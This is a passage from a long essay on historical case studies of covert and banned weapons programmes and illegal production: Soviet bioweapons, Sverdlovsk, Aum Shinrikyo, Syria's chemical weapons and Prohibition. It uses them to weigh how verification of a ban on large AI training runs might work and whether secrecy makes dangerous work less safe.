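Eleven days after the explosion, workers at Windscale in north-west England discovered a fire in a reactor. They had been heating its graphite core to release energy that builds up there during use. The procedure was routine but had become less predictable, and the temperature sensors were not in the hottest places. They put the fire out the next day. The fire released about 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine by the first estimates, and more by later ones. This total is not directly comparable with the one for the explosion, because curies of different substances do different amounts of harm. Within days the government had banned milk from nearby farms, and the ban eventually covered about 500 square kilometres.

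The causes look similar. Both plants were under pressure to produce plutonium quickly, and their operators lacked instruments that would have shown them the danger. Windscale did have chimney filters, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on during construction, and they caught much of the radioactive dust.

The two governments responded very differently. A British inquiry reported within three weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only an edited version and kept the full report secret until 1988, but even this account led Britain to close both Windscale reactors and soon set up a nuclear inspectorate. Among those who stored waste like Mayak's, only Soviet engineers could learn from the accident there.

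Public knowledge of a plant's existence does not make it safe. Americans had known about the Hanford plutonium plant since 1945, but when its operators deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment in December 1949, people living downwind did not find out until 1986. Mayak, Windscale and Hanford all kept secrets from their neighbours. Secrecy had its most obvious effect after something had gone wrong, when it determined who was warned and who could learn from the accident. Three plants are far too few to show whether secrecy also made accidents more frequent.

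None of these plants was hidden from inspectors, so programmes that broke the treaty would provide more relevant evidence. Iraq's programme provides some indirect evidence. Davis and Kay found that its enrichment equipment met the highest engineering standards and that the chemistry buildings at Tarmiya had massive air filters. The filters would have protected people nearby, but they would also have trapped particles that could reveal the work, so they may not be a sign of care. At the height of the bombing in 1991, Iraqi staff moved irradiated reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. This was hazardous, but it was an emergency measure for material that Iraq had declared. The inspectors were looking for weapons work and did not compile an accident record, so their findings cannot show whether the hidden plants were more dangerous than lawful ones.

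### What carries over to AI

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI training would pose no worse problems than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Two similarities support his view: AI training and nuclear programmes both depend on specialised equipment from a few suppliers, and both need large plants with a lot of power. The scale of inspection is also similar. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one recent year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That number of facilities is slightly higher than the highest estimate given earlier for the number of data centres above 10 MW. Verification cost the agency about $150 million in 2022, less than many AI companies spend on chips.

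Other parts of the nuclear inspection system have no equivalent for AI. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Syria after the government had cleared the site. A building that once held AI chips would contain no such trace of what they had computed. Inspectors can also usually tell a bomb factory from a power station once they are inside, whereas a data centre can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see details of the work that companies and armies want to protect. Daley worries that better analysis tools will make this worse, because they let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data, and governments will respond by sharing less.

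A covert AI project could also move faster than a secret nuclear programme. Iraq spent nine years on its secret plants and still had no bomb, which left many chances for a defector or a lucky discovery to expose them. A covert project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the compute used for GPT-5 in about six months. If enforcers arrived after that, they could seize the chips, but the developers might already have copied the model elsewhere. The IAEA is still looking for 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium, but uranium, unlike a model, cannot be copied.

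## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, has no inspectors, whereas nuclear inspectors at least have declared facilities to start from. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then ran the largest known programme that violated it.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but it allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. A weapons laboratory can therefore look much like a vaccine laboratory. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find out how the staff intend to use their results.

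A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its drug companies' commercial secrets. The treaty now has 189 members and still has no inspections.

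President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet government kept its own and, according to Infection Control Today, expanded it in secret. In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, an agency that officially served civilian medicine. Biopreparat grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 employees, with research institutes, pilot plants and factories. Some of the factories made civilian products, which gave them an innocent reason to own equipment that could have been switched to making weapons in a war. The army ran its own, older sites separately.

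This secrecy slowed the Soviet programme. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes progress slowly because scientists learn much of their craft from each other, and secrecy rules keep them apart. Even so, over almost two decades the Soviet Union built a programme far larger than the American one had been.

### What the insiders revealed

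In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. By then the treaty had been in force for 14 years. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and confirmed what Pasechnik had said.

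Very few of the organisation's tens of thousands of employees talked. Many of them probably didn't know what their work was for. Alibek did know, but he has said he believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Rewards for whistleblowers may not tempt people who think their own country is only keeping up with a rival that cheats.

The United States and Britain at first raised Pasechnik's information with Moscow in private. In January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to ask, but their hosts had hidden the most incriminating work and denied everything else. The team left convinced that the programme was real, but the Soviet government continued to deny it.

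Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and banned it by decree that April. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites. Western teams visited several Russian civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited drug company plants in return. The arrangement broke down before anyone from the West had entered the Russian army's biological sites, even though the Russian government had already admitted to the programme, which should have made inspection easier.

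### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people fell ill with anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. Most of the known patients died, usually within a few days of their first symptoms. The army had a microbiology facility called Compound 19 in the south of the city.

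News of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet journals attributed it to meat from infected animals. American agencies believed that Compound 19 had leaked anthrax into the air. Such a leak would have been strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, doubted its explanation. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that the intelligence came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, Soviet physicians visiting the United States described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

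Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues were able to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak without those records. They had a list of 68 dead whose families the Russian government was compensating, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists, and interviews with relatives and survivors. Local pathologists had also kept notes on 42 autopsies. After removing three doubtful names and adding one unidentified man, the researchers counted 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

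The researchers knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, so they mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area helped to fix the date. They had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April and going home each evening. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April, according to weather records from the city's airport. Fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month had the wind in that direction.

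Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, when people were already ill, although other records mention a sheep slaughtered in late March. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, and bad meat would not explain why the cases lay downwind of the compound.

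The chairman of a Russian government committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases near it than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud spreads sideways as it drifts, so it becomes thinner but reaches more people. They concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

The true death toll could be higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that said up to a thousand. But Meselson and colleagues found that the compensation list agreed well with their other sources, and they think it may include most or all of the dead.

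They could not establish what had gone wrong inside the compound. The usual explanation comes from Alibek, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. This is plausible but second-hand, since Alibek worked for Biopreparat and the army ran Compound 19. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing toward the main part of the city. That looks much too high. At a ceramics factory in the middle of the strip, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers became ill. If all 1.2 million residents of Sverdlovsk had received the same exposure, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

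Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying, without giving details, that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause".

### What secrecy did to the response

On 11 April, nine days after the release, doctors confirmed that the disease was anthrax. Judging by the dates that Meselson and colleagues list, at least 14 people had died before then. Another 48 died that day or later, the last in mid-May.

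Some of these deaths were probably avoidable. Among those who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and in one case 43 days after. If the army had warned the city on 2 April, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone in the strip before most of the victims felt ill. But the army took little or no part in the medical response.

The civilian authorities took many measures, but much of this work addressed the wrong cause. Police shot stray dogs, officials at road checkpoints burned uninspected meat, and posters warned people about sick animals. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, but the factory workers who had stood beside those patients on 2 April needed them more.

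Other measures made little sense as a response to bad meat. Fire crews washed buildings and trees in the district where most patients lived, and workers paved its dirt streets. In mid-April, clinics there began a vaccination campaign that reached about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people. Some officials may have known the real cause or only noticed where the patients came from, but no one told the patients. Soviet officials had treated the people living around Mayak the same way in 1957.

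Alibek later wrote that the Soviet government responded to the accident by moving anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a remote site in Kazakhstan. The move probably made another disaster on this scale less likely, and it also made the programme harder to discover.

### Did breaking the law make the programme careless?

There are several reasons to doubt that the ban made the Soviet programme less careful. Unless it did, the Sverdlovsk accident doesn't support the argument that a ban leaves dangerous work to reckless people, though it is the most obvious historical example for that argument.

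Compound 19 was working with anthrax decades before the Convention existed. The Soviet programme also seems to have caused a deadly outbreak while its work was still legal. In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said thirty years later that the source was a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Some Russian scientists dispute this. If Burgasov was right, the Soviet Union was running dangerous experiments and hiding the results before it had a legal reason under any treaty to hide them.

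The American programme before 1969 is the closest lawful counterpart. Between 1943 and 1969, the army recorded 456 infections among workers at Fort Detrick, its main biological laboratory, and three of the workers died. This was fewer than ten infections per million hours worked, or at most about two a year for every hundred full-time staff. Fort Detrick had a dedicated safety department, which developed much of the protective equipment that laboratories now use and shared its methods with civilian scientists. This would have been harder for a programme that denied its own existence.

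The American programme was also secretive. In 1950 the navy sprayed bacteria it believed to be harmless over San Francisco without telling residents, who learned of it only in the 1970s.

Accidents have also happened at lawful civilian laboratories. In Birmingham in 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a university smallpox laboratory, caught smallpox and died. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year because it did not meet new international standards, and its staff had been hurrying to finish their experiments. The approaching restriction may have made them less careful, even though they were working openly and lawfully.

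In 2003 and 2004, researchers caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Beijing the infection spread to other people, and one researcher's mother died. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The government's animal health institute shared the site with a vaccine company, and the two had disagreed about who should pay to repair the drains.

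The accident most like Sverdlovsk happened at a licensed vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in the summer of 2019. The factory had treated its exhaust with expired disinfectant, and the wind carried bacteria to people nearby. More than 10,000 tested positive for brucellosis, which causes a long-lasting fever.

| Accident | Status of the work | Known human harm | When the public learned the likely cause |
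| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aralsk, 1971 | secret, not yet banned | 3 deaths | about 30 years later |
| Birmingham, 1978 | lawful | 1 death | within weeks |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | secret and banned | at least 66 deaths | disputed from 1980, established by 1994 |
| SARS, 2003–04 | lawful | 1 death | within weeks |
| Pirbright, 2007 | lawful | none | within days |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | lawful | over 10,000 infections | about four months later |

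The lawful laboratories made the same kinds of mistake as the secret ones, such as neglecting maintenance and rushing work, but they were usually much quicker to tell people. In Birmingham, health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of Parker's contacts, and the government later published an inquiry.

Sverdlovsk still killed far more people than any accident at a lawful facility in the table, but carelessness need not be the reason. A weapons plant prepares microbes to spread through the air and kill, which a vaccine maker has no reason to do, so the same faulty filter is much more dangerous at a weapons plant. If a ban stopped only the safer kinds of work, the remaining projects could cause worse accidents even if their staff were as careful as everyone else.

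Insiders at lawful laboratories can also be a threat. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* describes accidental anthrax infections among laboratory workers as rare, with one recent documented case, in Texas in 2002. It also covers the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that an employee of an American army laboratory had sent them, but he died before he could be tried.

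### The missing accident rates

Comparing these programmes properly would require the number of accidents and the amount of work in each. Both figures are available for Fort Detrick, but nobody outside Russia has seen the Soviet programme's accident records or knows how many of its staff handled dangerous microbes.

A rough calculation shows how incomplete the public record is. Suppose that 3,500 people, about a tenth of Biopreparat's staff, each worked with dangerous microbes for 2,000 hours a year. At ten infections per million hours, the upper limit for Fort Detrick, there would have been 70 infections a year. Only a handful of Soviet cases have become public, too few to show whether Biopreparat was much safer or much more dangerous than Fort Detrick.

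In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, accidentally pricked himself with a needle and died of Marburg virus. Another Vector worker died of Ebola after the same kind of accident in 2004, when the institute was doing lawful research.

Large releases are easier to count than infections among staff because they kill people in the surrounding town, but there are too few of them to estimate a rate. The American programme ran for 26 years with no known outbreak of this kind, while the Soviet programme had one known outbreak in the 17 years between 1975, when the Convention took effect, and Yeltsin's decree. If both programmes had run the same risk each year, a single accident would have fallen in the Soviet period about 40 per cent of the time (17 ÷ 43). The Soviet programme was also much bigger, so it is even less surprising that the one known outbreak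 happened there.

The evidence that secrecy made the Sverdlovsk accident deadlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the programme's illegality caused the accident. The programme was secret before the ban, and Soviet officials would probably have confiscated the hospital records even if it had been legal.

### The Reedley laboratory

A much smaller private case came to light in Reedley, a farming town in California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city inspector, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a November 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, she went in and found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. She told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction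 on the property. Local officials searched the building with a warrant in March 2023.

Some of the laboratory's 32 refrigerators and freezers had failed or were failing because the improvised wiring could not power them. Staff threw dead mice into an ordinary rubbish container. The fire department said that a fire would force it to evacuate at least a city block because of the flammable and corrosive chemicals. One worker said that he and his children had fallen ill around the time he was looking after the mice, but nobody has shown that the laboratory was the cause. A veterinarian who examined the animals saw no immediate danger to people.

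The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen using a false name. His company sold COVID-19 tests imported from China as American-made. He had moved the business from Fresno, where a customer's lawsuit had led to a court-ordered inspection (Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026)). Inspectors there found microbes and toxins stored in juice and soda containers (KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*). Zhu and his partner had hired people with no relevant experience, such as phone salespeople and supermarket workers, because they "would not ask any questions". In this case, the need to hide the business seems to have made it less safe, because trained staff might have reported it.

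In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which were for fraudulent test sales and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. Headlines since then have described him as convicted of running an illegal biolab, but as of March prosecutors had not charged him with that, and his lawyer denied he had run one (Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026)). In late October his sentencing was set for 14 December, after a hearing on his request for a new trial, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

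In January 2026, police searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu after a tip from someone who had worked there, and removed more than 1,000 samples. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that the FBI found mostly components for diagnostic tests, along with some older, non-engineered influenza samples. The FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to public health but could not explain why the material was there. Federal prosecutors later dropped their gun charges against the property manager, while a county charge of improper waste disposal remained (KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*).

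The contents of the Reedley vials are still unknown. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, but it worked only from the labels. Many vials had no label or carried a code that nobody could fully decipher. Local officials later reported a freezer marked "Ebola", but they had no photograph of it, and the containers inside did not carry that name. The officials had asked the CDC to test the samples and offered to pay, but it refused. In July 2023 the officials destroyed the samples under a court order.

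## Chemical weapons: Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, wanted to kill large numbers of people, whereas the operator of the Reedley laboratory seems mainly to have been running a fraud. On 20 March 1995, members of the group released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people. Police had been receiving warnings about the group for more than five years. Syria's government also hid chemical weapons, but from international inspectors to whom it had promised a full account.

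### Money, scientists and legal protection

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from its own members, some of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) draw on interviews and letters in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They warn that their informants had memory gaps and their own points of view. The head of the biological programme refused to talk to them.

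Aum began as a yoga studio in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, later preached that the world was about to end, and full-time members had to give the group everything they owned. Japanese officials estimated its assets at over $1 billion, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Aum also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold Asahara's bath water, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one town in return for leaving.

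Aum's leaders included a physicist, a virologist, a doctor, and a chemist who reportedly joined because the group had better laboratories than his university. Front companies bought land, equipment and chemicals for Aum.

In 1989 Aum applied to the Tokyo government for recognition as a religious corporation, which would bring tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Officials first refused because parents had complained that their children had left home to join. Members then held demonstrations, confronted officials and threatened to sue the governor, and the government gave in that August.

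By then Aum's leaders had committed the group's first murder, killing a follower to keep an accidental death secret. In September 1988 a man had drowned during religious training. Asahara feared that the news would damage the group while it was seeking recognition, so the leaders secretly burned the body. A friend of the dead man knew about the cover-up, and they strangled him after he tried to leave the group.

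### Five years of warnings

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1989 | A lawyer acting for members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge lay in their home. | Police visited Aum 16 days later, when Asahara was in Germany. |
| 1990 | Villagers protested after Aum bought land through a front company. | Police arrested three leaders for fraud but did not learn of the weapons work. |
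| Summer 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building in Tokyo. | Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. |
| June 1994 | Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. | Police suspected a local resident who had weedkiller at home. |
| July and November 1994 | Fumes escaped from Aum's compound near Mount Fuji. | Police found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil outside. |
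| January 1995 | The press reported the traces. | Aum began destroying evidence. |

The information about the untested samples comes from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research. The rest of the table follows Danzig and colleagues.

By late 1994 the police had strong evidence that somebody at Aum's compound was making nerve gas, but Japan had no law against making it. They could prosecute Aum only for other crimes, such as murder or kidnapping. Parliament passed a law against sarin in April 1995, a month after the Tokyo subway attack. Japan had banned biological weapons in 1982, but the police did not know about Aum's biological work.

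Aum's religious status probably also made officials more cautious. The incidents in the table took place in five prefectures, each with its own police force, which would have made them harder to connect. Most of the warnings also had innocent explanations when considered individually; a bad smell, for example, usually has a harmless cause.

Eventually a fingerprint linked an Aum member to a kidnapping, and police planned a raid for 22 March 1995 (20 March, according to the Senate investigators). Tokyo officers had borrowed protective equipment from the army. But Aum had recruited members of the armed forces, and some of them warned the group about the raid. In response, Aum's leaders decided on 18 March to attack the subway lines that served the police headquarters.

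The police still disrupted the programme more than they realised. After the fraud arrests of 1990, Aum's leaders thought a raid was imminent and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume the biological work until 1992. When the press reported the soil traces in January 1995, members went three days without sleep to destroy chemicals, and the cleanup lasted until the end of February. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor." Enforcers of an AI ban might similarly delay a small covert project without finding it, though an AI developer can hide or copy files much faster than Aum could empty a factory.

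### What secrecy did to the quality of the work

Aum's biological programme failed. Its members produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid in 1990 and released it at targets that included Japan's parliament, apparently without making anyone ill. The man in charge had trained with viruses, but his programme used bacteria. The group avoided ordinary suppliers, partly because someone might trace the purchases, so it worked with unsuitable material. It also twice began mass production without establishing that its product worked.

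The chemical programme did better, though its leaders had unrealistic plans. In 1993 the chemist made a few grams of sarin in a small laboratory. Hideo Murai, who ran Aum's science division, then told him to make about 70 tonnes. Aum built a factory that eventually employed 100 members. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million, but the factory never produced any finished sarin. Aum made the sarin for its attacks in laboratories. Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, blamed the factory's failure on the leaders' inability to manage a large project, but he thought it would have succeeded within a few more years.

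Danzig and colleagues identify two causes of the poor work. The leaders did most of the sensitive tasks themselves, which protected the secret but left them without skills that others could have supplied. They also had authority over technical questions they did not understand, and some exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. In December 1993, an engineer warned Murai that a vehicle he was preparing for an attack would catch fire. Murai ordered him to carry on. The vehicle caught fire, and the fumes nearly killed the driver.

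Only the first of these problems clearly comes from secrecy. Aum's members believed Asahara was divinely inspired, and he had people locked up or killed when they displeased him. A lawful organisation with a leader like that would make bad technical decisions too. Secrecy probably made matters worse, because the engineer could not go to a regulator.

Aum is a poor guide to how often small groups succeed, because a group that tried something similar and quietly gave up might never be recorded. Still, despite great wealth, trained scientists and years of weak policing, Aum accomplished much less than it planned. Danzig and colleagues do not find this reassuring, and stress that the group kept going after repeated failures until it produced something deadly.

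They also think the chemists had an advantage because they could check a product within an hour, while the biologists never knew what they had made. AI development is more like the chemical work in this respect, since a developer can test a new model almost immediately. A small covert AI project might therefore waste less effort than Aum's biologists did on things that do not work.

### Accidents at Aum, and at lawful plants

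Danzig and colleagues report repeated accidents in Aum's chemical and biological programmes and very little protection for workers. One Aum member fell into a tank of biological material and nearly drowned. Several others inhaled what Aum had made but stayed healthy because the material was harmless. Bleek thinks that members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to a working weapon too, so the absence of known deaths in the biological programme doesn't show that Aum was careful.

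Aum made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry. It had already stopped production and destroyed much of its stock, and its chemist had two days to make more from what remained, using an improvised method. Because of the rush, the sarin was about half as potent as the sarin used in Matsumoto, which reduced the number of victims and probably saved lives.

Nobody has published a count of Aum's accidents, so its accident rate is unknown. In the mid-1990s, American chemical manufacturers recorded between five and six injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, according to official labour statistics. At that rate, a factory as big as Aum's would have had five or six cases a year, most of them minor. The few known accidents in Aum's programmes therefore do not prove that it had more accidents than a lawful plant, but nerve-agent poisoning is far more serious than a typical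 factory injury.

Weapons-destruction plants are a closer match, because their workers handle the same substances. Between 1990 and 2023, the United States destroyed almost 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The plants had small leaks and exposed some workers, but no leak is known to have killed anyone living nearby. The plants had air monitors, protective suits and outside reviewers, and they could take decades to finish the work. Aum's factory let fumes escape twice in its last year.

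But a licence does not guarantee safety. In December 1984 a lawful pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed several thousand people, far more than Aum killed deliberately. The authorities knew about the factory, but nobody made its operators run it safely, and they had let several safety systems fall out of use. People living nearby did not know what to do when the gas reached them.

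### How the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with cheats

The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992 and in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*, it does not specifically address terrorism. But it requires each member to make the same activities crimes under its own law, which would have closed the gap in Japanese law that protected Aum.

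Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors check. The inspectors also make routine visits to commercial chemical plants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Under Article IX, a member with doubts about another can ask the OPCW's executive council to clarify the matter, or skip this step and request an inspection of any site in the other country. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The host cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors outside the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive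 in the country.

Either founding power could apparently veto an inspection under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues. Chemical inspections are much harder to block, but they take longer to start.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asked for one might have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused country would appear innocent, and it could retaliate with a request of its own.

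*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites the year before and reported finding nothing forbidden. Another inspection might have settled whether they had missed something, but the bombing made that harder to find out.

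### What Syria declared and what it kept

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad denied responsibility, but his government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn to avoid American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to Al-Bab (2025), 41 facilities at 23 sites.

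All the banned chemicals that Syria had declared left the country in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. But the OPCW had confirmed only the removal of what the government had declared, and the government later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete. People on social media were therefore wrong to take the removal as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

Inspectors soon found traces of undeclared substances in some of their samples, which gave them reason to suspect more than careless bookkeeping. In 2016, the OPCW's director-general complained about Syria's answers in a scathing report. The inspectors eventually listed 26 problems with the declaration. In June 2025, 19 were still unresolved, including possible undeclared weapons, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

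Chemical attacks also continued after Syria joined. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had carried out several in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons until then. In 2021 other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia had already used its veto to protect its ally Assad from stronger action by the UN Security Council.

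The inspectors therefore knew fairly early that Syria's account was unreliable, but they could not find the missing weapons. They had the legal authority they needed, because in 2013 the OPCW's council had given them the right to inspect any site that another member linked to the programme, without a formal challenge. But they had to know which sites to visit, and they were working during a civil war while the government deceived them.

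### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors full access. By the OPCW's annual conference in November 2025, inspectors had made seven trips, inspected 23 suspected sites, interviewed at least nine witnesses and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to Syria's representative, quoted by Ammon News. But the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared by then (Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026)).

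In May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of bombs and rockets at several of these undeclared sites (Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 bombs like those used in one of the 2017 attacks and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta. It also said the authorities had detained 18 people, including senior officers (Arab 48's *سورية* (2026)). The new government has an interest in blaming Assad, but the OPCW has confirmed that the weapons exist and that he never declared them.

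By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026)). Nobody knows how many weapons remain. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that they could fall into the wrong hands.

At least some of these weapons probably stayed hidden for more than 12 years after Syria joined the treaty. As in Iraq, inspectors made their largest discoveries after the government had lost a war. The Assad government had also secretly built a nuclear reactor in the 2000s, so it had experience with concealment. This is discouraging for any treaty that relies on inspectors to find what a determined state has hidden, even when they already have suspicions.

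Under the treaty, Syria still gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and the plants it had declared, which left it far less to use in the rest of the war. A state could respond to an AI ban the same way, by declaring most of its chips and hiding the rest. If it had a million H100-equivalents and declared 98 per cent of them, the remaining 20,000 could still do nearly four times as much computation in a year as was used for GPT-5.

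Almost no public evidence exists about how safe Syria's hidden programme was. In July 2007, before the country joined the treaty, an explosion at a military site near Aleppo killed at least 15 soldiers. *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that they had been fitting a chemical warhead to a missile, while the government blamed hot weather and stored explosives. By contrast, an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of Syria's declared chemicals in the summer of 2014 without any reported leak. These two cases are not enough to support a conclusion about secrecy, but inspectors are now collecting documents that may include the programme's accident reports.

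## Illegal alcohol and drug production

Covert weapons programmes are too rare for anyone to estimate how often hidden work goes wrong. Bans on alcohol and drugs provide much more data, because thousands of people have broken them at the same time. Economists can estimate the amount of evasion, and health officials can count some of the resulting injuries.

### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

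From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Drinking them remained legal, as did alcohol for industry, medicine and religious services.

Illegal sellers did not report their sales, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, had to estimate consumption indirectly. They used deaths from alcoholism and from cirrhosis (a liver disease common among heavy drinkers), hospital admissions for alcohol-related psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. The two economists first worked out how these measures rose and fell with drinking in years that had sales figures, then applied the same relationship to the Prohibition years. In simplified form, if a measure M depends on consumption C:

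M = a + b × C, so C = (M − a) ÷ b

They found that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-ban level when the ban began, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Drinking was about the same just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-ban level. This suggests the ban was no longer limiting drinking much by the end, although the Depression had also left people with less to spend.

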